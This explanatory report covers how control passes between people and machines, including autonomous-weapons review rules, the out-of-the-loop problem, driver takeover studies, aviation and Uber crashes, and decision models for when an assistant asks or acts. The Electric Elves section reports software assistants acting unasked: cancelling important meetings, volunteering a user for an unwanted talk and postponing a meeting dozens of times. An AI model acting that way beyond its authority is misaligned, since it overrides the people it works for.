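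Review is the main control over autonomous weapons. Three senior officials must approve a weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before troops receive it. A substantial change to its algorithms, targets or intended surroundings requires a new review. The weapon must keep to the time and area its commander intended. If it cannot, it must break off the attack or ask an operator for further input. Its display must make clear which actions the operator takes and which the machine takes, a requirement the first version of MCAS would have failed.

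The Department of Defense exempts some weapons from this senior review, including those that defend bases and crewed vehicles against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle. An operator must supervise them, and the weapons may select objects such as missiles as targets, but not people. The exemption is based on the argument from speed and covers cases where targets are easiest to identify, though the Tornado shows that a machine can still mistake an aircraft for a missile. As for responsibility, anyone who authorises, directs or operates an autonomous weapon must do so with appropriate care and within the law of war.

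These details may already have changed. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the defence secretary 90 days to update the directive and ordered a review every year. *Defining Autonomy*, from the think tank CSIS, dates the memorandum to 5 June 2026, which put the deadline at 3 September. It also describes this as the directive's first fixed schedule for revision. The House and Senate have also drafted provisions on autonomous weapons for the annual defence bill. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes the House version as less specific than the Senate's and more deferential to the Pentagon.

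Military doctrine is moving toward more authority for machines. In April 2026, the Pentagon revised its guidance on choosing targets. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report published by NDTV, quotes passages that anticipate AI starting actions and people monitoring them. The guidance also warns that the speed of future wars may require fully autonomous systems. The Pentagon told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that its AI does not select or strike targets by itself. That statement describes present practice, so it can be true even if the guidance anticipates a different future.

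Arguments over these rules often go wrong because people use the same words for different things. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* says writers routinely confuse semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that a person has chosen, with operator-supervised ones, which choose targets while a person watches. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* says no international definition exists. Draft rules at United Nations talks on autonomous weapons once required a person to verify any target that AI had selected. UNN's *The United States and Russia have relaxed rules for combat AI*, citing The Washington Post, reports that the American and Russian delegations had this requirement removed, along with the requirements that such weapons behave predictably and reliably.

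## Why is it hard for a person to take over from a machine?

The right to overrule a machine only helps someone who can take over in time, and people who have been watching a machine are often in a poor position to do so. They may have very little time. A driver who spends ten seconds working out what is wrong at 130 km/h travels about 361 metres before acting.

### What watching does to people

Designers often automate a job because they think the operator is unreliable. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper on process industries such as chemical plants, Bainbridge pointed out that they then leave the operator whatever tasks they could not work out how to automate. They also ask the operator to check that the machine is working, even though they installed it because it does the job better. Bainbridge explained why people do badly in this role, and later researchers call the condition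 being "out of the loop".

Attention is the first thing to go. Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep watching a display on which very little happened for more than about half an hour. Making operators write down the readings doesn't solve this, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. An alarm can do the watching, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. (A road is more interesting than the displays in those experiments, so half an hour isn't a limit for drivers.)

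The operator's understanding of the situation also gets worse while the machine is in control. People who ran plants by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing, so they could make predictions and decisions that would be useful later. Someone who has to take over at once has no time to do this. In a 1995 experiment by Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris, people who had relied on an expert system for navigation decisions were slower to decide after it failed than people who had been deciding for themselves. Those who had relied on the system perceived the information about as well as the others but understood it less.

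Skill also fades without practice. An experienced plant operator changes the output smoothly with a few adjustments, while a novice overshoots, corrects and overshoots again. After a long period of only watching, an expert may control the plant like a novice, and will find it hard to tell whether an odd reading comes from a fault in the plant or from a clumsy correction. Bainbridge knew of one plant where the operators would switch the process to manual on the night shift unless managers were present. Running it manually would have kept the operators in practice.

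When people rely on automation, they keep some skills better than others. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft reasonably well by hand. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display. A 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues suggests that skills can decline quickly. After four Polish centres introduced AI for colonoscopies, doctors working without it found precancerous growths in 22.4% of patients, down from 28.4% before. The study compared two periods and did not assign doctors at random, so other changes may have contributed to the drop.

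A machine hands control back to a person in the cases it can't handle. It may also have masked the problem until then, because a control system compensates for a growing fault until it reaches its limit. For example, an autopilot can hold an aircraft level against a worsening imbalance, so the crew may first learn of the problem when the autopilot disengages. The person taking over is unlikely to have the extra skill or the extra time that the situation then requires.

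Some drivers say their cars hand back control when the driving gets difficult. Perry and Ammari (2026), in *Navigating Algorithmic Opacity*, interviewed 16 Americans who owned cars with driver assistance, 12 of them Teslas. One said the assistance cut out "whenever things get slightly confusing". Another said that on back roads the system would switch itself off at a right-angled bend it couldn't see around, while the car was still going fairly fast.

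### Who has control?

A takeover can also go wrong because the person is mistaken about whether it has happened. A false belief about who or what is in control is called mode confusion. On 6 July 2013, the pilot flying Asiana Airlines Flight 214 into San Francisco believed that the automatic throttle would maintain the aircraft's speed, but the pilot's own earlier actions had put the throttle into a mode in which it no longer did. The aircraft slowed, lost height and hit a seawall short of the runway, and three of the 307 people on board died.

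A person can also take over by accident, as some drivers in Perry and Ammari's study did. One said that most of his handovers happened this way, because he would tap the brake by reflex when entering a corner and the system would switch off. His car also needed steady pressure on the wheel to show that he was there, which he maintained by resting his elbow on the armrest. If he flinched and gripped the wheel, he took over even though he "didn't want it." Another driver said that barely touching the brake pedal was enough to take over.

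These drivers noticed what they had done. A driver who didn't notice would be in the same position as the crew of Flight 401, relying on a machine that had handed the job back. Sixteen volunteers can't show how often that happens, but their accounts point to a flaw in the design. Either the car or the driver has control, and drivers switch between the two with movements they have made for decades without thinking.

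### How long does a takeover take?

Most of the measurements come from cars. The driver must watch the road throughout under partial automation (Level 2), but under conditional automation (Level 3) may do something else until the car issues a takeover request.

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. Nearly all the studies used simulators, and five used real cars. Takeover time ran from the request, or from the event that called for a response, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The mean of 520 averages from different experimental conditions was 2.72 seconds. The averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, and the longest came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown.

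To find out what changes the time, Zhang and colleagues compared conditions within the same study:

| Comparison | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Long warning instead of a short one | +1.35 s |
| Holding a phone or other device | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand, instead of alert and unoccupied* | +1.19 s |
| Other traffic on the road* | +0.49 s |
| Hands-free visual task, such as watching a film | +0.29 s |
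| A takeover request, instead of none | −0.58 s |
| Second takeover, instead of the first | −1.00 s |
| Sound or vibration, instead of a visual signal alone* | −1.41 s |

The rows with an asterisk are based on five or fewer studies. The effect of a long warning is less worrying than it looks, because people tend to use the extra time when they have it. The effect of practice matters more for safety, because many experiments have the same person take over several times in an hour, while a real driver may go months between takeovers.

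The standard deviation of 1.45 seconds describes the spread of group averages, so it doesn't show the slow individuals within each group. Martens and Zhang (2020), two members of the team, stress in *Transition from automated to manual driving* that individuals could take much longer and that collisions are outliers in the distribution. Conditions with longer average takeover times also had more variation between drivers (a correlation of 0.82), so a designer who plans for the average will fail the most people in the situations that take longest.

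Zhang and colleagues found that urgency made people take over faster. *Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time*, a later meta-analysis of 51 studies, instead associated urgent requests with 37% longer takeover times. The earlier result is more convincing because three different methods of analysis supported it. The later meta-analysis also found that takeover time increases with the time available, which is hard to reconcile with urgency slowing people down.

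### Touching the controls and driving safely

A driver can have both hands on the wheel without understanding what is going on. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025), a review of 100 articles, therefore separates physical readiness from the first deliberate input. Researchers usually define that input as turning the wheel more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake more than 10%. Getting the hands and feet into place is largely a reflex and takes about the same time across situations, but the time to a deliberate input varies a great deal because it includes working out what to do.

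A driver who deliberately takes control still has to complete the manoeuvre. In the simulator experiment reported in *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025), 57 people each had to take over nine times at 100 km/h, with seven seconds each time before they would reach a crash blocking their lane. Everyone avoided it, but drivers who had five or six seconds left after taking control steered and braked more gently, felt safer and were more satisfied with their performance than those with less time.

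This doesn't establish that five or six seconds is the right amount. Every warning was seven seconds long, so the only way to have that much time left was to take over within one or two seconds. Quick drivers and easy situations may account for some of the benefit. The drivers' own preferences are more informative. Most wanted more than seven seconds, and slower drivers wanted more than quick ones. With *T* as the takeover time in seconds, the preferred warning was roughly

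6.14 + 0.86*T*

A driver who needed two seconds to take over would want about 7.9 seconds of warning, and one who needed four would want about 9.6.

A fast takeover can still be a bad one. In the 51-study analysis, shorter takeover times were associated with harsher braking and steering, and with moderately more crashes. Emergencies probably explain part of this, because they make people both hurry and crash, but a driver who reacts quickly can also swerve before checking the next lane.

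On real roads, too, the danger often continues after the driver has control. In *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, Wang and Zhou (2026) collected recordings of 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers of cars with driver assistance. They analysed 6,206 in which the driver continued along the lane, leaving out those made to turn, change lanes or stop at a light. When drivers braked or steered, they usually began before the system switched off, typically by less than a tenth of a second.

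Wang and Zhou measured danger by time to collision, which is the gap to the vehicle ahead divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. In 2,031 cases the gap was still closing when the system switched off. In 78.5% of these, time to collision fell lower in the next five seconds than at any point in the previous five. When drivers braked, average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after the system switched off.

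The drivers did not necessarily brake badly. If *s* is the gap, *c* the closing speed and *b* how much harder the driver is slowing than the vehicle ahead, time to collision changes each second by

−1 + *sb*/*c*²

Suppose the gap is 30 metres and closing at 10 metres per second, so the time to collision is 3 seconds. If the driver brakes 2 m/s² harder than the vehicle ahead, the gap will stop closing after five seconds, with five metres to spare. But time to collision still falls at first, because the formula gives its initial rate of change as −1 + 60/100 = −0.4. It would rise at once only if the driver braked more than 3.3 m/s² harder than the vehicle ahead.

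The recordings show that a collision-avoidance system should keep assessing the danger after control switches to the driver, while their braking takes effect. The recordings can't establish what would have happened if the systems had stayed on.

### Air France Flight 447

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 carrying 228 people from Rio de Janeiro to Paris was cruising over the Atlantic at 35,000 feet. The captain had gone to rest, leaving two copilots in the cockpit. Ice crystals blocked the tubes that measure airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected. The BEA, France's air accident investigation agency, reported that the copilot in the right-hand seat said "I have the controls" and pulled the nose up.

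The left-hand speed display was wrong for only 29 seconds. If the crew had held a normal cruising attitude and engine power, as the procedure for unreliable airspeed requires, the aircraft would have stayed in the air. Instead it climbed to about 38,000 feet, losing speed. The stall warning, which means the wings are about to lose lift, sounded continuously for 54 seconds while the copilot kept pulling the nose up.

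The other copilot then said "controls to the left" and took over. The first copilot took control back almost immediately without saying anything. The two control sticks on an Airbus don't move together, so neither pilot could feel what the other was doing. The captain returned to find the aircraft falling at about 10,000 feet per minute. By now the measured speeds were so low that the computers rejected them and silenced the stall warning. When the copilot lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do, the speeds became valid and the warning started again. The aircraft hit the sea 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, killing everyone on board.

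The Flight Safety Foundation reports that the investigators thought shock could explain the first sharp pull on the stick but not why the copilot kept pulling. AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report* quotes their conclusion that the crew's failure to understand the situation and the breakdown of their cooperation made each other worse. Neither copilot had practised flying by hand at high altitude with unreliable airspeed. A longer warning alone might not have saved them, because they had more than four minutes and never recognised the stall.

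### The Uber test car

The operator of an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, had almost no time at all. On the night of 18 March 2018, the car was driving itself at about 70 km/h when Elaine Herzberg walked across the road ahead, pushing a bicycle. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the last seconds:

| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | The car's radar detects Herzberg |
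| 5.6 to 1.2 | The software classifies her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and repeatedly restarts its prediction of her path |
| 1.2 | The software recognises the danger but, by design, holds off braking for one second in case of a false alarm |
| 0.2 | An alert sounds and the car begins to slow |
| 0.02 | The operator takes hold of the wheel |

Herzberg died. The operator had been looking down at a phone and looked up only about a second before the impact. The Board named this distraction as the probable cause and also blamed Uber for weak oversight of its operators and for doing too little about the complacency that automation encourages. A few months before the crash, the company had cut the crew of each car from two people to one.

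The design relied on the operator to see the danger before the car gave an alert, since nobody can respond to an alert in 0.2 seconds. This meant watching for danger through hours of driving in which nothing needed doing, a task that Bainbridge had called humanly impossible 35 years earlier. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company, but in 2023 the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

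### What driving rules require

The main international rule for Level 3 cars is UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping on motorways at up to 130 km/h. A car reaching its limits must issue a takeover request and keep driving while the driver responds. It must make the request more insistent within four seconds. If nobody takes over, it must switch on its hazard lights and bring itself to a stop. It normally can't begin stopping until at least ten seconds after the request began, but it can begin earlier after a severe fault. If a collision is imminent, it must brake or swerve without waiting for the driver.

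When the car knows about an event in advance, such as the end of the motorway, it must issue the request early enough to stop before getting there. The regulation generally limits braking in this stop to 4 m/s², and at that rate a car travelling at 130 km/h needs about 163 metres to stop. If the car holds its speed for the full ten seconds before braking, it covers another 361 metres, so it has to issue the request at least 524 metres ahead.

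A ten-second warning is ample for an average takeover. According to the formula from the simulator study, it would also satisfy drivers who need up to about 4.5 seconds to take over, but not slower ones. However, the car does not simply give up control after ten seconds, and this protects people better than any particular length of warning.

Level 2 systems come with no such guarantee, because the driver is supposed to be ready at every moment. A newer UN rule, Regulation No. 171, requires these cars to monitor whether drivers are paying attention and warn them if they aren't. Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the person in the driving seat isn't responsible for how the car drives while an approved system is driving, and that protection ends only after a takeover request has given them time to respond.

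### Remedies

Earlier warnings help up to a point. In the experiments covered by the Liang review, the recommended warning time ranged from 5 to 15 seconds. In one of them, researchers tested warnings from 3 to 60 seconds and settled on 10. In another, older people preferred a 45-second warning to a 15-second one. A request that comes too early can look like a false alarm. One experiment gave drivers one signal to prepare and a later one to act. A seven-second gap between the signals worked well, but with a nine-second gap drivers turned their attention back to what they had been doing.

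A machine can't warn a person about a danger it hasn't detected, or ask them to take over because of it. Wang and Zhou examined 749 critical takeovers individually, and in 97 of them a vehicle that was clearly visible on the video was missing from the car's recorded data, late to appear there or inconsistent with it. They can't tell which component was at fault.

Keeping the person engaged addresses the cause more directly, but it is hard to do for long. Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the plant by hand for a short period each shift, or giving them practice in a simulator. Inventing extra faults to keep operators alert would backfire, because they would stop trusting the machine. The most reliable systems may need the most training, since their operators get the least practice at work. Constant vigilance is also unpleasant. A driver in Perry and Ammari's study found it exhausting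 to be always a hundredth of a second away from grabbing the wheel.

The car can hand over control gradually, by sharing the steering with the driver and slowly reducing its own part. The driver and a motor both turn the steering wheel, so the driver can feel the car's steering and the car can detect the driver's. In a 2005 experiment by Paul Griffiths and Brent Gillespie, people who steered with this kind of help followed a path at least 30% more accurately and needed to look at it less. The experiment tested shared steering, not takeovers, but a gradual change should at least prevent a tap or a flinch from transferring all control.

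Sharing has a weakness when the two disagree. Suppose the car combines the driver's steering angle, *h*, with its own, *m*, as

α*h* + (1 − α)*m*

and raises α from 0 to 1 over four seconds. Halfway through, an obstacle appears. The driver steers 10 degrees left and the car steers 10 degrees right. Either would avoid the obstacle, but the average is zero, so the car drives straight into it. Designers therefore need a rule for conflicts.

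A machine that can reach a safe state by itself depends much less on a person responding quickly. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown wherever it is simple and cheap. Faults that unfold within seconds, as in some nuclear reactors, need an automatic response. If designers can't make that response reliable and a failure would be unacceptable, they should not build the plant. An aircraft can't simply stop in flight, and *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robot safety, makes the same point about a robot that is balancing, supporting a person or holding something hazardous. For such a robot, the safe response might be to put the load down or step back slowly.

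Stopping can also do harm on the road. On 2 October 2023, another car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi in San Francisco. The taxi hit her and stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact and carried out the standard response, which was to pull over. The taxi dragged her about six metres. Pulling over is usually sensible, but the software had not detected that she was under the car.

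A remote helper can also assist a vehicle that has stopped or can't determine how to continue. Driving it remotely has all the problems of a takeover, plus the delay in the connection. At 50 km/h, a delay of 0.3 seconds means that the remote driver sees the car about four metres behind where it is. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, has its remote staff give advice instead. The car sends a query, such as whether a lane is closed, and the helper answers it or suggests a path. The car keeps control throughout and can reject the suggestion, so a slow answer delays the trip but doesn't leave the car without a driver.

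Remote helpers still join in the middle of a situation, with little time to understand it. In January 2024, a Waymo car in San Francisco went through a red light after a remote helper gave it a wrong instruction. Too many requests can also overwhelm helpers. When a power cut darkened traffic lights across the city in December 2025, Waymo cars sent so many confirmation requests at once that answers came late, and stationary cars added to the congestion. Remote help works best when requests are rare and unrelated, but a large power cut makes many cars request help at the same time for the same reason.

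### What to say, and how to accept

Whoever takes over, the handover should supply as much as possible of the picture that the person has missed. The robot-safety survey names six things to communicate. For a car approaching roadworks at 110 km/h, they might be:

- **State:** 110 km/h in the left lane, with a lorry alongside on the right.
- **Hazard:** the left lane closes in 600 metres.
- **Task:** staying on this motorway for another 40 kilometres.
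- **Limits:** the car can't follow the temporary lane markings.
- **Options:** slow down and merge behind the lorry, or let the car stop.
- **Time left:** 12 seconds before the car begins to stop.

Reading all this aloud at an ordinary pace would take longer than the 12 seconds, so a designer has to put most of it on a display beforehand and save speech for the hazard and the best option. The survey bases its list on earlier work and doesn't test it, so we still don't know the best order or the right amount of information for a hurried driver.

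The recipient also has to accept control. In US flight training, the standard procedure is for one pilot to say "You have the flight controls", the other to answer "I have the flight controls", and the first to repeat "You have the flight controls". The first pilot keeps flying until the other has answered, so someone is always in control. On Flight 447, the copilots swapped control twice within seconds, the second time without saying anything. Later, both were moving their sticks at the same time.

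The survey recommends that handovers involving machines be just as explicit, with a record of who or what had control, when that changed and whether the recipient really took over. Regulation No. 157 partly meets this recommendation. During a takeover request, gripping the wheel turns the system off only if the car also confirms that the driver is attentive, for instance from where they are looking. This check would have prevented the driver who flinched from turning the system off by accident.

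A strict exchange can't work the same way in both directions, though. A driver who sees a child run into the road must be able to brake at once, without confirming anything. It makes more sense to let people take control immediately, with a clear signal that they now have it, and to require their acceptance before the machine gives control back.

Hospitals have tested whether structured handovers between people reduce errors and harm. In I-PASS, a programme for doctors changing shifts, the outgoing doctor says how ill the patient is, summarises the case, and lists what needs doing and what might go wrong. The incoming doctor then restates the main points. Amy Starmer and colleagues reported in 2014 on 10,740 admissions at nine children's hospitals. After the programme began, medical errors fell from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions, and preventable harm fell from 4.7 to 3.3. Handovers took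 about two and a half minutes per patient, roughly the same as before.

That study compared hospitals before and after the change, and the programme also included training and a publicity campaign, so the structure of the handover may explain only part of the improvement. A randomised trial of a similar programme in eight intensive care units, published in 2018, had more modest results. Clinicians less often felt unprepared because of a poor handover, but the trial detected no change in how long patients stayed.

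Doctors also have advantages that drivers lack. The doctor taking over arrives alert, knows medicine and can ask questions, while the outgoing doctor stays responsible until the handover is finished. An operator who takes over a drone at a planned meeting point could have most of these advantages, and could restate the situation before accepting control. A driver with ten seconds to take over can't do this, so the car has to use other signs that the driver understands the situation, such as whether the driver has looked at the lorry before starting to merge.

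## How can a system work out when to transfer authority?

A car that counts down ten seconds before stopping follows a timetable that regulators set in advance. Other systems have to work out when to pass a decision to a person and how long to wait for the answer. The simplest rule is to refer a decision to a person whenever the system is uncertain. This works if the person replies promptly or if a delay affects nobody else. But suppose the drone's pilot program is uncertain about the right height and refers the decision to the photographer, who is busy with a faulty camera. The aircraft flies past the target while the program waits for a reply.

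### Electric Elves

In 2000, researchers at the University of Southern California ran into this problem with their own meetings. Their system, Electric Elves, gave each member of a research group a software assistant called Friday, named after Robinson Crusoe's servant. Friday could reschedule meetings, order lunch and volunteer its user to give a talk. It tracked the user's location, partly by GPS, and asked the user questions through an office computer or a handheld device. The Fridays coordinated using STEAM, the teamwork system from the simulated helicopters.

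Friday's hardest regular decision was whether its user would get to a meeting on time. The user usually had better information, but questions were a nuisance, and other attendees might already be waiting. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) describes a first version that learned from examples. Friday recorded a dozen facts about each situation, then asked what the user wanted done and whether it could decide such cases alone in future. A learning program turned the answers into two sets of rules, one for what to do and one for when to ask.

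When the rules told Friday to ask, it waited indefinitely, and so did everyone in the meeting room. The researchers therefore added a time limit. If the user had not replied within five minutes, Friday acted alone. Performance improved, but once the system was running around the clock it made some serious mistakes:

- Tambe's Friday cancelled a meeting with the division director, because it had generalised too far from its examples.
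- Pynadath's Friday cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the five minutes ran out.
- One Friday postponed a meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.
- Tambe's Friday volunteered him for a presentation that he did not want to give.

The time limit ended the waiting, but it forced the program to make decisions it had asked for input on because it couldn't make them well. The limit also applied equally to every decision, although cancelling a meeting by mistake does far more harm than postponing it.

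### Planning for silence

Scerri and his colleagues replaced the single question with what they call a transfer-of-control strategy, a planned sequence of actions that continues until a person or machine makes the decision. Some actions transfer the decision to a particular person or machine, while others change the team's commitments to allow more time. For example, Friday might ask its user about a meeting, postpone the meeting by 15 minutes if there is no reply, ask again, and finally decide alone.

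To compare strategies, the researchers calculate the expected utility of each one, which is its average result if the same situation came up many times. Take the strategy of asking a person and then letting the machine decide at time *T* if no reply has come. Let *Q*ₕ be the value of the person's decision, *Q*ₘ the value of the machine's, *W*(*t*) the cost to the team of waiting until time *t*, and *p*(*t*) the probability density of a reply at that time. The expected utility is

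EU(*T*) = ∫₀ᵀ *p*(*t*) [*Q*ₕ − *W*(*t*)] d*t* + [1 − ∫₀ᵀ *p*(*t*) d*t*] × [*Q*ₘ − *W*(*T*)]

The first part covers cases where the person replies in time, and the second covers cases where the machine has to decide.

Suppose the person's decision is worth 10 points and the machine's is worth 6. The person replies at a constant rate of 0.2 a minute, so a reply takes five minutes on average. Waiting *t* minutes costs 0.05*t*² points, because people get more annoyed the longer they sit there. At any moment, waiting a little longer brings a gain of 4 points at a rate of 0.2 a minute, or 0.8 points a minute. The cost of waiting rises by 0.1*t* points a minute. Waiting pays as long as

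0.2 × (10 − 6) > 0.1*t*

The two sides are equal at 8 minutes, when the machine should take the decision back. By then there is an 80% chance that the person has replied. This strategy has an expected value of about 8.0 points, compared with 6 for acting at once and 7.5 for waiting indefinitely.

The best deadline depends heavily on the person:

| Average time to reply | Value of the person's decision | Best time for the machine to decide | Expected value | Expected value of waiting indefinitely |
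|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 10 | 8 minutes | 8.0 | 7.5 |
| 20 minutes | 10 | 2 minutes | 6.2 | −30 |
| 1 hour | 10 | 40 seconds | 6.0 | −350 |
| 5 minutes | 7 | 2 minutes | 6.2 | 4.5 |
| 5 minutes | 6 | At once | 6.0 | 3.5 |

The machine should give a slow person less time to respond, because each extra minute of waiting is less likely to produce an answer. With someone who takes an hour, the machine gains only about 0.02 points by asking, so even a slight nuisance from the question would outweigh the benefit. If the person's decisions are no better than the machine's, the machine has no reason to wait.

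The machine should take the decision back in this example because each minute of waiting loses more points than the last. If every minute lost 0.5 points, the machine would make the same comparison each time, 0.8 against 0.5, and should leave the decision with the person however long that took. If every minute lost 1 point, it should never ask. So the original rule of asking and waiting is sometimes right, even when other people are affected.

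Postponing the meeting can improve on both. Suppose the machine can do this once, which loses 1 point but restarts the penalty for waiting from zero. The best plan is to postpone after 6 minutes without a reply, then wait up to 8 minutes more. This raises the expected value from 8.0 to about 8.25. Postponing helps most when the chance of a reply is moderate, because extra time makes little difference if the person is very unlikely to answer or answers quickly anyway.

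### Choosing the strategy in practice

Friday's users moved around, and their reply times changed as they did. They took about five minutes to answer on an office computer and an hour on a handheld device. For a request to give a talk, they took about two days. Scerri and colleagues used these averages, with assumed costs, to compare four strategies. Some of their results were:

| Meeting and user's location | Act at once | Ask and wait indefinitely | Ask, then act | Ask, postpone, then act |
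|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small meeting, user in the office | 14.8 | −277 | 41.9 | 42.1 |
| Small meeting, user away from the department | 14.8 | −60 million | 31.4 | 28.0 |
| Large meeting, user in the office | 14.6 | −7 trillion | 30.7 | 30.7 |
| Large meeting, user away from the department | 14.6 | −200,000 trillion | 14.6 | 7.7 |

The user was an active participant in the small meetings and a passive one in the large ones. The extremely large losses come from an assumption that the cost of waiting grows exponentially, so only their sign and rough order mean much. The other columns are more useful. Postponing was slightly better than not postponing in one situation and clearly worse in two, so a Friday that always used the same strategy would sometimes do badly.

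The researchers used a Markov decision process to choose a strategy for each situation. This describes a problem as a set of states, the actions possible in each, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and the reward or penalty for each step. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state, not on how it came about. Friday had about 2,800 states for each meeting, which combined details such as the time left before the meeting, the user's location, whether the user had replied, and how often Friday had already postponed the meeting.

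The software then works out the best action in every state by looking ahead to the states that could follow. In the worked example, a reply has an 18% chance of arriving in any given minute. After three minutes, waiting one more adds 0.35 points to the penalty for an expected gain of 0.18 × 4, or about 0.7, so the best action is to wait. After nine minutes, another minute adds 0.95 points for the same expected gain, so the best action is to decide. The result is a table, called a policy, that lists an action for each state. Friday looks up its current state and takes the listed action. If the user leaves the office, the state changes and Friday may switch to a different plan.

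The model penalized the earlier mistakes directly. A wrong cancellation carried a large penalty, so Friday asked before risking one. Each postponement carried a larger penalty than the last, and a fourth was not allowed, so Friday chose one long postponement over several short ones.

Ten people used the system heavily between June and December 2000, and the Fridays monitored nearly 700 meetings. Most users had about half of their meetings postponed or cancelled, and for most of them, Friday made at least half of these changes without being told to. None of the four serious mistakes happened again. This is encouraging, but the users included the system's designers, and the researchers did not run the old and new versions side by side. The researchers also judged whether Friday's choices were reasonable themselves.

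The researchers also found that Friday didn't always need the full model. The group chose speakers for its research meetings by an auction in which the Fridays submitted bids, and the software had to decide when to stop waiting for better ones. The costs and the pattern of bids were much the same every time, so three lines of code would have closed the auctions within a few hours of when the full model did. The code gave a human leader time to choose and then picked the best bid.

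As the researchers raised the penalty for postponing a meeting, Friday's policy called for asking the user in more states at first, and then in fewer. The user's opinion is most useful when the penalty is moderate. If the penalty is small, a mistake hardly matters and Friday can postpone without asking, and if it is large, Friday can safely rule out postponing.

### When is a question worth the interruption?

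The worked example included a penalty for waiting but none for interrupting the person with a question. In 1999 Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research published a rule that accounts for the interruption. His program, LookOut, helped people manage their calendars. When a message arrived that might be about a meeting, LookOut could open the calendar and start scheduling the meeting, ask whether the user wanted this, or do nothing.

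The choice depends on the probability, *P*, that the user wants the help. In a simplified version of the rule, acting brings a benefit *b* if the user wants it and does harm *c* if not, a question costs *q*, and doing nothing is worth zero. The expected values are:

- **Act unasked:** *Pb* − (1 − *P*)*c*
- **Ask first:** *Pb* − *q*
- **Do nothing:** 0

Asking is better than doing nothing when *P* is above *q*/*b*, and acting is better than asking when *P* is above 1 − *q*/*c*. Suppose the benefit *b* is 6, the harm *c* is 4 and the burden of asking *q* is 1. The program should do nothing if *P* is below 17%, ask if it is between 17% and 75%, and act if it is above 75%.

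The same program should behave differently when the user is busy. If the penalty for asking a question is 2, the program should ask only when *P* is between 33% and 50%. If the penalty is above 2.4, that range disappears, and the program should act without asking if *P* is over 40%. The program should therefore not ask every time it is unsure, even if the user always replies at once, because an unwanted calendar window may bother a busy person less than a question about it would.

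LookOut was designed on the assumption that users would answer promptly. Scerri and colleagues point out that LookOut's rule would need changing for a team whose other members are waiting. A designer could easily combine the two methods by subtracting Horvitz's penalty for asking a question from the expected utility of a strategy that begins by asking. In the worked example, asking raises the expected value from 6 to 8, so it is worth doing if the penalty for interrupting is less than 2.

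### Passing the controls back and forth

Friday transferred one decision at a time, but control of a moving vehicle can pass back and forth repeatedly, and each transfer takes attention and carries some risk. Sandeep Banik and Naira Hovakimyan of the University of Illinois have developed a series of models for this case, starting with *Flip Co-op* (2025). The person and the machine have the same goal, and only one of them steers at a time. The machine can get control only if both agree, but the person can try to take it without the machine's agreement.

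A one-variable version shows how the models work. Suppose the machine is steering. Let *g* be the extra loss the team expects from now on if the machine keeps steering instead of the person. If the person is the better driver at this point, *g* is positive. Taking over adds a loss of *h* for the person's effort and attention, and an agreed handover adds a further *a* for the machine's part in it. An override without agreement works with probability *p*. Compared with leaving the machine in control, an override reduces the expected loss by *pg* − *h*, and an agreed handover reduces it by *g* − *h* − *a*.

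Banik and Hovakimyan (2026), in *Flip-Team*, use an example in which *h* is 0.35 and *a* is 0.2. If *p* is 0.8, the savings are:

| Extra cost of leaving the machine in control (*g*) | Saving from an override | Saving from an agreed handover | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −0.11 | −0.25 | Machine keeps control |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.15 | Person overrides |
| 1.5 | 0.85 | 0.95 | Both agree to switch |

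In general, an override becomes worthwhile when *g* reaches *h*/*p*, which is about 0.44 here. Agreement becomes the better method when *g* exceeds *a*/(1 − *p*), which is 1.0 here. Agreement carries a larger penalty than an override but always works, which matters most when leaving the machine in control would lead to a large loss.

The range in which an override is best exists only if *p* is greater than *h*/(*h* + *a*), which is 0.64 in this example. With a less reliable override, the machine should keep control until *g* reaches *h* + *a*, or 0.55, and then the two should agree to switch. (The published theorem applies the two override thresholds here as well, which puts the switch in the wrong place.)

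When the person is steering, the two should pass control to the machine only if this would save more than 0.55. So in some situations, whoever has control should keep it even if the other would do slightly better. This stops control from switching back and forth whenever conditions change a little.

The models define *p* inconsistently. In *Flip-Team* it is the chance that an attempted override succeeds, which might be low because the controls respond slowly. In a companion paper, *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (2026), it is the chance that the person intervenes. Both papers use the same formulas, which suit only the first meaning. They include the full cost *h* whether or not control changes hands, which makes sense if the person tries and fails, but not if they never try. If *h* applied only when the person intervened, an override would be worthwhile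 whenever *g* was more than *h*, regardless of *p*.

The distinction matters to a designer, because a better switch would fix a slow override and do nothing for an inattentive person.

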